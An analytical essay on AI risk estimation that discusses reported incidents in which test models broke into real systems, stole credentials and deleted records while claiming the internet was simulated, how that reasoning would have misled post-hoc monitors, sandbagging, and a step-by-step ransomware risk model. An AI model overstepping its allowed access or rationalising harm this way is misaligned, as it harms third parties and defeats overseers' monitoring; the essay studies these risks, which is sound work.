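- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened across four runs.
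- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but usually attacked anyway, and it held back only when the evidence was unambiguous.

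Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing. Both were already known. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but judged that this didn't significantly raise the risk of serious harm. In the formula, the incidents hardly changed the probability that known misalignment occurs, which was already high, but they raised the estimate of the harm it can do. Anthropic says they changed its view of how severe the consequences can be.

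### What an actual event shows

An actual break-in shows that capability, propensity and opportunity were all present for that particular harm in that setting, as does a worm found on computers across the city.

For worse harms, the event is only partial evidence. Let S be the smaller harm that happened and L a larger one that hasn't. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(L | S) = Pr(L and S) / Pr(S) ≤ Pr(L) / Pr(S)

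If an assessor had given the break-in a probability of 0.05 and a catastrophic act a probability of 0.001, learning of the break-in could raise the second figure to 0.02 at most. If the assessor had given the break-in a probability of 0.5, the limit would be only 0.002. We therefore learn most about larger dangers from unexpected events. These incidents were unexpected, since Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

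The estimate stays below that limit because of the details of the incidents. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, didn't try to hide what they had done, and didn't coordinate with other agents. A model secretly working against Anthropic would probably have behaved differently.

The incidents are also weak evidence about frequency. The first three involved six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Most of the 141,000 runs probably never put the model in that position. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because those models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

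#### A wrong belief about opportunity

The worm-writing model in the first example was harmless partly because its machine had no network connection. Here the people running the tests wrongly thought they had the same protection. Suppose an assessor had put capability at 0.9, propensity at 0.3 and the chance of a real connection at 0.001. The product is 0.00027. If the connection is actually open, that last factor is 1 and the product is 0.27, a thousand times higher, even though the model is the same.

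The mistake also affected many runs at once. If each of 141,000 runs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being connected, about 141 would be. A shared configuration error can connect thousands of them, so an assessor who treats O as a small, independent chance in each run will badly underestimate the worst case.

Nobody noticed the January incident until August, although the model hadn't hidden anything. The discovery came after Anthropic's February report and METR's review of Opus 4.6, in which METR had taken some reassurance from weeks of public use without major incidents. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, because the incident involved an early version in a test, but the wider record was worse than it looked. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity, which is much better evidence than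 the earlier lack of reported incidents.

A separate mistake involved biological weapons. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in the August report that these filters had an 11-month gap, and it revised its February verdict as a result. In both cases, Anthropic had believed that a safeguard was in place when it wasn't.

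Fixing the connection removes this opportunity, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That is plausible, but isolation isn't always available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

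#### Persuading the monitor without trying to

Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But new monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as not real.

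Biased reasoning is a shared cause like the one in the calculation, since it made the attack more likely and also made a monitor more likely to excuse it. But it doesn't fit Anthropic's definition of a covert capability, which requires the model to undermine oversight intentionally. Even if the claim about covert capabilities were entirely true, occurrence and mitigation failure would still be correlated. An assessor who calculated the risk separately for "claim holds" and "claim fails" would need to allow for some dependence within each case.

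### Is the factoring useful?

thezvi calls the formula an "accounting identity". Any expected harm equals the probability of its cause times the harm if the cause occurs, and dividing misalignment into known and unknown kinds is bound to cover everything. The formula can't be wrong, but it doesn't provide any numbers either, and the numbers are the hard part. Nobody can count how often an unknown kind of misalignment occurs.

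He also doubts the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context could be "the model is confident that nobody is testing it" or "the model has a lot to gain", and misalignment that appears only in such a context could be more dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere.

His objection to the list of pathways is more serious. Anthropic again treats low risk on its listed pathways as a sign of low risk overall. thezvi replies that you learn little about the dangers you haven't thought of by dealing with eight that you have, much as a student who has seen the exam questions proves little by answering them. The analysis also concentrates on intentional harm and sets aside honest mistakes, though much of the damage from recent failures at OpenAI was incidental. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating support him, since they included an attack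 on an unrelated company during a test, which is not one of the eight pathways.

Independent checking has so far been limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Such a review can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but not whether the description is complete. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the four incidents.

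The best argument for factoring the risk is that it makes disagreements specific. thezvi accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claims that Anthropic would probably mitigate it and that the pathways are sufficient. If the report had given only a single verdict of "low", he could only have agreed or disagreed. The formula also counts unknown misalignment separately, so an assessor can't leave it out just because no test has found it.

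Anthropic could have made its rating more precise by showing how much of the move from "very low" to "low" came from more severe known misalignment, how much from weaker mitigation, and how much from doubt about what its tests can detect. Ideally, it would have given separate estimates for models with and without strong covert capabilities.

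## Models of cyber misuse built from separate steps

Anthropic's formula estimates the harm that a model might do through its own misalignment. When a criminal uses a model to attack a company, the criminal supplies the intent and the model supplies some of the skill. Propensity in this case is the model's willingness to help, since it may refuse. The company's defences largely determine the opportunity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes cyberattacks as intentional but leaves open whether a person or an AI carries them out, because in theory AI agents could run a whole attack alone.

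The contributions of capability, intent and opportunity are hard to separate. Whether a break-in succeeds depends on both the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and a clumsy attack is enough against a server that nobody has updated. Capability can also create intent, because more people attempt a crime when it becomes easier.

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to quantify the cybersecurity risks of AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts were used to study one scenario, in which a skilled gang breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

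### Ransomware in nine steps

For each scenario, the calculation is

expected annual damage = gangs × attacks per gang per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Murray and colleagues included a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They left out "defence evasion" because gangs have to evade defences at almost every step, so a separate step would count the same failures twice. The table gives their estimates for a gang without useful AI, with a 5th to 95th percentile range. It omits two preparatory steps that they treated as certain to succeed.

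| Step | What the gang must do | Probability | Range | Benchmark used for AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Exploit an internet-facing application | 0.60 | 0.25–0.90 | BountyBench |
| Execution | Run its own code | 0.50 | 0.20–0.90 | BountyBench |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 0.70 | 0.25–0.90 | BountyBench |
| Discovery | Find the valuable systems | 0.85 | 0.70–0.95 | None |
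| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 0.65 | 0.50–0.80 | Cybench |
| Collection | Gather sensitive files | 0.90 | 0.75–0.95 | None |
| Command and control | Keep in contact with its software | 0.90 | 0.80–1.00 | None |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 0.85 | 0.70–0.90 | None |
| Impact | Encrypt the company's data | 0.80 | 0.60–0.90 | Cybench |

The nine probabilities multiply to 0.064, so if 10 gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 128 attacks succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom, so the total is $102 million a year.

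Two checks suggest that these baseline numbers are reasonable. The estimates imply about $600 million in ransoms a year when scaled up from these 10 gangs to everyone in the trade, and the analysis firm Chainalysis put the real figure for 2024 at $813 million. In the second check, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. Neither check is precise enough to rule out a twofold error.

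The calculation leaves out the model's refusals. Because determined users can still get round the safeguards of leading models, it assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, and so treats propensity as certain. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If AI would raise the damage from $100 million to $200 million, and 30% of gangs could get past the refusals, the expected damage would be about $130 million. Multiplying the whole $200 million by 0.3 would give $60 million, which wrongly assumes that refusals also prevent the damage gangs would do without AI.

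### From a benchmark score to a probability

To estimate AI's effect, the team used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked each set by difficulty and chose five tasks ranging from easy to hard. For each task, they asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely a gang with that AI would be to succeed at a given step. The five estimates are points on a curve that relates benchmark performance to the probability of success, and the assessor can read off values in between.

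The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of the 50 combinations of five tasks and ten factors, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers in a workshop and made all 50 estimates again. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already had a probability of 0.85 or more.

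The link between task and step is often weak. Cybench stands in for the gang's skill at negotiating a ransom, on the grounds that some of its puzzles involve cryptography and that better encryption may put more pressure on the victim. Even a perfectly measured Cybench score would be weak evidence of negotiating skill, so the estimate for that step must rest mostly on the expert's general impression of AI.

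For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists. They used both on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities to estimate damage, so halving three of them cuts the result to an eighth. The two groups can therefore disagree widely about the damage even when their probabilities for each step are close. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times larger.

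### Carrying the uncertainty through

The team turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities they used one whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 gangs, but possibly as few as 5 or as many as 60, the mean is 17.5. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

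Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the modeled annual damage with the best AI of late 2025 was between $9 million and $1.7 billion (5th to 95th percentile), with a peak near $103 million. With an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a peak near $196 million.

The $103 million is not directly comparable with the earlier $102 million, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure was calculated by multiplying most likely values, and the result can be very different from the most likely value of the product. For late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values of the nine steps gives a success rate of 11%, but the simulated success rate peaks at 1.6%. The simulated peak is lower because several steps have ranges that extend much further below the most likely value than above it, and most draws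 contain at least one low value.

The shape of the ranges can also produce strange results. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder some attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the most likely number stays the same. In the example with 10 gangs, lowering the highest value from 60 to 20 cuts the mean from 17.5 to 10.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

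### What a new test result changes

Murray and colleagues model each scenario as a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the ransomware network, for example, one arrow runs from BountyBench to execution and another from Cybench to lateral movement.

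When a new AI model gets a higher BountyBench score, the assessor enters the score and the network recalculates only the values that depend on it, which are the probabilities of the first three steps in the table, the number of gangs, and the number of attacks per gang. If each of these five values rises by a tenth, the probability of success goes from 6.4% to 8.5% and the damage from $102 million to $165 million. The probability of encrypting the data stays at 0.80 because it depends on the Cybench score instead.

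This method adds evidence in an orderly way, but it has two weaknesses. BountyBench affects five factors, so if it exaggerates a model's practical skill, all five will be too high. And no arrow connects BountyBench and Cybench, so an excellent Cybench result doesn't change the estimate for execution, even though a model that is good at one kind of hacking is probably good at the other.

Adding the missing arrows requires many more estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which lead to different attacks. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson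 and colleagues say is rarely justified.

### A coarser method for more kinds of harm

Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's method of tracing how faults lead to accidents and estimating how likely each sequence is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI more broadly than SaferAI does. Assessors first look for hazards in the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, including hazards that come from incompetence. They then trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms. They record the results and the assumptions behind them in a report card.

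Their likelihood formula, as Murray and colleagues quote it, has only three factors:

Pr(harmful scenario) = Pr(capability exists) × Pr(misused, if it exists) × Pr(harm, if misused)

The first factor is capability, the second combines the attacker's intent with how readily the model helps, and the third depends mainly on the target's defences. Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the formula doesn't require them to be independent.

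Assessors choose probability bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. If two of the three factors lie between 0.1 and 1 and the other lies between 0.01 and 0.1, their product lies between 0.0001 and 0.1. Assessors can't tell from that range whether a risk is above or below 1%, but they could still tell that one risk is much larger than another. Wisakanto and colleagues give up precision for coverage, which is sensible for harms that have never happened. Ransomware has a record of past attacks, so SaferAI has more evidence to support its extra detail there.

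### Whether to split the forecast at all

Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate each step separately rather than ask experts directly how much damage ransomware gangs will do next year with a given AI model. Their reasons are that narrow questions are easier to answer and that benchmarks measure narrow skills. Separate estimates also show which improvements would help attackers most. Making execution certain would double the gang's success rate, while making collection certain would raise it by only a ninth. If two reviewers disagree about the total, they can find the step they disagree on.

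But Murray and colleagues also admit that splitting an attack into finer steps can make the estimate worse. A chain covers only the routes its builders thought of, much like each pathway in Anthropic's sabotage reports, while an expert who judges the outcome directly can allow for other routes. Experts who estimate separate steps may also imagine different attacks, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any single attack. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used only three success probabilities, which leaves less room for this mismatch.

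Leaving out how attackers and defenders react may matter more than the precision of any step. More gangs may join in if attacks become very profitable, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. The ransomware calculation holds defences fixed because it assumes attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. An expert asked about next year's losses would probably account for these reactions, though perhaps badly. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justify more detail.

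Another criticism is that long chains make an outcome look too unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple stage fallacy. People list many stages, give each a middling probability, and multiply. They forget that if the early stages have happened, the later ones are probably more likely too. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 1, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

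In this example, a gang's attack on a company has six steps. Half of all companies have weak defences, and the gang succeeds at each step with probability 0.9. The other half have strong defences, and the probability is 0.5. Within each group, the steps are independent. The gang doesn't know which kind of company it has chosen.

| Step | Judged alone | Assuming only the previous step succeeded | Assuming all earlier steps succeeded |
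|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Whole attack | 0.118 | 0.174 | 0.274 |

The last column is correct because a gang that has completed five steps is 95% likely to be inside a weakly defended company, where the sixth step should be easy. Judging each step alone understates the attack's probability by more than half.

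The middle column matters because Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume success only in the previous step. This works if the experts take that success to mean that the gang has also completed every earlier step. An expert who considers only the previous step will give an estimate that is too low. The team avoided a related error by drawing all the values in each simulation run from a single expert. If one expert puts all six steps at 0.9 and another puts them at 0.5, the average of their estimates for the whole attack is 0.274, but averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 0.118.

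The best-known failure of this kind is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, gave each a probability of about one half, and multiplied them. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, but a candidate who had survived four of those stages would surely have had a better than even chance of surviving the fifth.

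In AI, the usual example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

Carlsmith judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so the simplest version of the criticism doesn't apply. The estimate is still very sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Raising each of the first five by 0.1 increases the result from 5% to 12%, and few people can tell whether such a premise has a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

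There is little evidence on which approach works better. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as support for splitting questions up, but all three are much older than current AI systems. A good test would be to ask one group of experts to estimate next year's ransomware losses and another group to estimate the separate factors, then compare both results with the actual losses a year later. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no such record for catastrophes, and they recommend comparing several imperfect risk models instead.

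An assessor can already ask the same experts how likely each step is to succeed and what share of attacks succeed overall. If their probabilities for the steps multiply to 6% but they believe that 20% of attacks succeed, they have either set the probabilities for the later steps too low or left out a route that gangs use, and the assessor can ask them which.

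## Rules that rest on a single condition

A ransomware forecast needs an estimate for every step, but a company deciding whether to restrict a model sometimes needs only one. If an assessor can show that capability, propensity or opportunity is almost certainly missing, they don't need to estimate the other two or work out how the three depend on one another. Two kinds of safety rule use this shortcut. Capability thresholds require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes starting instead with where a model is deployed and what it has access to.

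### Limits that hold under any dependence

Suppose an assessor has a probability for each of C, P and O but no idea how they are related. Pr(D) still can't exceed the smallest of the three probabilities, but there is also a lower limit. A model is harmless only if at least one condition fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure:

1 − Pr(D) ≤ (1 − Pr(C)) + (1 − Pr(P)) + (1 − Pr(O))

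Rearranging this, and remembering that a probability can't be negative, gives

max(0, Pr(C) + Pr(P) + Pr(O) − 2) ≤ Pr(D) ≤ min(Pr(C), Pr(P), Pr(O))

The table applies these limits to the worm-writing model.

| Situation | C | P | O | Lowest Pr(D) | Pr(D) if independent | Highest Pr(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| One alarming test of each condition | 0.909 | 0.526 | 0.870 | 0.305 | 0.416 | 0.526 |
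| Capability nearly ruled out | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Capability certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Both limits can be reached. Of 1,000 models in the second row, 91 lack the capability, 474 lack the propensity and 130 lack the opportunity. If no model lacks more than one of these, 695 are harmless and 305 are dangerous. If the 91 and the 130 are all among the 474 that lack the propensity, 474 are harmless and 526 are dangerous.

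Sometimes the range is enough for a decision. A company that restricts any model with a Pr(D) above 0.05 should restrict the model in the second row and can clear the one in the third, however the conditions depend on each other. It would need to know more to decide about the models in the other two rows.

Clearing a model takes much less evidence than showing that it is dangerous. Pr(D) is guaranteed to be below 0.05 if any one of the three conditions has a probability below 0.05. To guarantee that Pr(D) is above 0.05, the three probabilities must add up to more than 2.05, so the assessor needs evidence on all three conditions.

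The limits assume that the three probabilities are correct. If capability and propensity are related, a propensity test is also evidence about capability, and an assessor who used each test to update only the probability of its own condition would calculate the limits from the wrong probabilities.

### The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold works as if propensity and opportunity were both present. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

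This approach is at its best when the other two conditions really are close to certain. From the lower limit,

Pr(C) − Pr(D) ≤ (1 − Pr(P)) + (1 − Pr(O))

Suppose millions of people have access to a model that can plan cyberattacks. Some will want to attack somebody, and a few will probably get past the model's refusals and find a poorly defended target. If propensity and opportunity each have a probability of 0.95, the probability of danger is within 0.1 of the probability of capability, so the company loses little by measuring capability alone.

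For a model that might misbehave on its own initiative, P could be 0.1 or much less, and the same shortcut restricts many more models than necessary. Of the 1,000 worm-writing models in the original example, a perfect capability test would restrict 500 to stop 20. That may still be worthwhile if the harm is terrible and the restrictions impose little burden.

Capability thresholds are also practical because developers can set them in advance and test capability before anyone outside the company uses the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* favors advance commitments because they leave companies less discretion around release, when the pressure to go ahead is presumably greatest.

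The shortcut requires convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability. One failed test is rarely enough, especially if the model could be sandbagging.

### Anthropic's policy in July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one the automation of research. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

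Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend only on what a model can do. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, regardless of how many people would want to do so. Once a model is over the threshold, the recommended safety argument is about opportunity. The developer should show that users can't easily get round the safeguards and that thieves can't easily steal the model's weights.

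The misalignment threshold combines capability with access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". That clause assumes propensity, so a well-behaved model could cross the threshold.

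The developer considers propensity later, when it has to argue that sabotage won't happen. Anthropic expects that this argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. Anthropic expects developers to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive or sabotage as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This order is sensible because the other evidence is essential only when Pr(C) is high.

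Anthropic had already run into this problem under an earlier version of the policy, which required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published the sabotage report on the model, which was a good decision because a threshold gives little protection if the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

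A model crosses the present, more specific threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also count if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so assessors would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

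### OpenAI's Astra and the end of the capability argument

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra, so it could no longer rely on a capability bound to show that the model was safe in this area. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. It could find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

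OpenAI acted before it was sure. It restricted Astra's network and tool access, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The upper limit on Pr(D) is a reason to act on "cannot rule out", because the limit is reassuring only while Pr(C) is small. By 1 September OpenAI was sure, and its *Path to Astra* describes the model as meeting the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access".

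With Pr(C) close to 1, the capability bound only says that Pr(D) is at most 1. The assessor is left with propensity and opportunity, and the limits become

max(0, Pr(P) + Pr(O) − 1) ≤ Pr(D) ≤ min(Pr(P), Pr(O))

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards. Alignment training is meant to reduce propensity, while monitoring and access limits are meant to reduce opportunity. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

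OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised a revision that better reflects the environments in which models operate.

If a model is known to have the capability, the arithmetic is simpler, because the only dependence left to account for is between propensity and opportunity. But the assessor has to estimate both for a model with that capability. A model that can break into well-protected systems might also break out of its test environment, so an estimate of Pr(O) based on a safeguard's record against weaker models could be far too low.

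### Apollo's alternative

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research argues that governance based on capabilities isn't yet mature enough to use systematically. It recommends acting on three things outside the model:

- Deployment context is the environment and the use. Apollo asks deployers to decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure and military uses are, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
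- Affordances are the resources available to the system, such as internet access. Deployers should ask whether the task needs each one, and what else it would make possible.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those resources. Deployers should grant the minimum that the task requires.

A company whose coding model needs to download software packages could let it read from one approved server, with no uploads and no other internet access. If this leaves a 0.02 probability that the model has an opportunity to release a worm, Pr(D) is at most 0.02, even if the model is certainly able and inclined to release one.

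The main attraction of this approach is that a deployer can cut access without first proving anything about the model. Limits on access also protect against ordinary malfunctions, which Apollo counts, along with misalignment, as possible triggers for a loss of control. In the revised Singapore research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise put "least privilege", which means granting only the necessary access, first among their ten principles for managing AI agents.

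Deployment context is slightly different because it affects the size of the harm as well as the opportunity for it. For example, the same error does more harm in a power station than in a photo album.

Access limits work only if they cover every pathway, and they can fail without anyone noticing, as they did in Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests. Apollo also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

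The most serious difficulty is that useful work requires access. Apollo expects economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into riskier settings with broader permissions. Society could then reach what it calls a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access for a single trigger to cause a severe loss of control. Each change to the system or its setting is then another roll of the dice. If every change had an independent 1% chance of setting off such an event, the chance of at least one in 50 changes would be

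1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

A limit on opportunity lasts only as long as the decision to keep access narrow. Apollo advises delaying the state of vulnerability where possible and, if it arrives, adding several layers of defence, including testing and monitoring.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples of each source of risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, and the propensities include "lawlessness", meaning a disregard for legal duties that would apply to a person in the same position. The affordances and other sources include access to tools, the number of users, and the motivation of people who might misuse the model.

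What developers must do with this information depends on the stage of the assessment:

| Stage | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluations of capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects |
| Estimating the risk | The probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers defined by capabilities; propensities and risk estimates are optional additions |

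The Code requires something like a joint estimate, but the tiers used in the final decision can rest on capability alone. Such tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). Developers must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability or safeguards that somebody might disable.

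This is a reasonable compromise, since capability is the easiest of the three to measure and the tiers don't prevent a developer from using the other evidence. But two models in the same tier could differ greatly in how they behave and what they can access, and only the risk estimate, or an optional addition to the tier, would show the difference.

A similar imbalance affects the Code's treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models, for which developers don't have to give independent evaluators free access after release. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on capability benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no *known* difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. The Code calls for a wide margin for uncertainty, but a developer that has hardly tested propensity is unlikely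 to know of a difference.

### Thresholds for risk itself

A risk threshold limits how probable a harm of a given severity may be. Applying one requires Pr(D) for each pathway and an estimate of the damage. A worm that stops work at a company for a day and one that shuts down hospitals may be equally probable, but a risk threshold can allow the first and forbid the second.

Other industries use such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI tests are far less precise. Lowering the probability that the worm model has the capability from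 0.5 to below one in a million would take ten reassuring results in a row with independent errors.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply reliably. A fixed limit would stop companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, and would help them spend safety money consistently. But it might tempt them to produce artificially low estimates. In the worm example, with priors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, Pr(D) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so a company that wanted to stay below 0.05 would only have to assume independence.

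Their recommendation was to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the latter for decisions. The link between the two is

Pr(D) = Pr(C) × Pr(P and O | C)

Suppose a company accepts at most a 1% chance of a worm release. If there is a 0.04 probability that a capable model would also have the propensity and the opportunity, Pr(C) can be as high as 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If the company gives the model open network access, which makes O certain, that probability rises to 0.1 and the limit on Pr(C) falls to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The company now has to be 90% sure that the model can't write a worm, instead of 75%. A capability threshold derived this way depends on assumptions about propensity and opportunity, so it becomes outdated when those assumptions no longer hold.

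Since 2024, frameworks have moved towards estimating risk but have not adopted numerical limits on it. Bengio and colleagues report that risk thresholds are still often defined through measurable indicators such as model evaluations, and list practical thresholds for unacceptable capability as a subject for further research. The EU's Code requires an estimate of probability and severity, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

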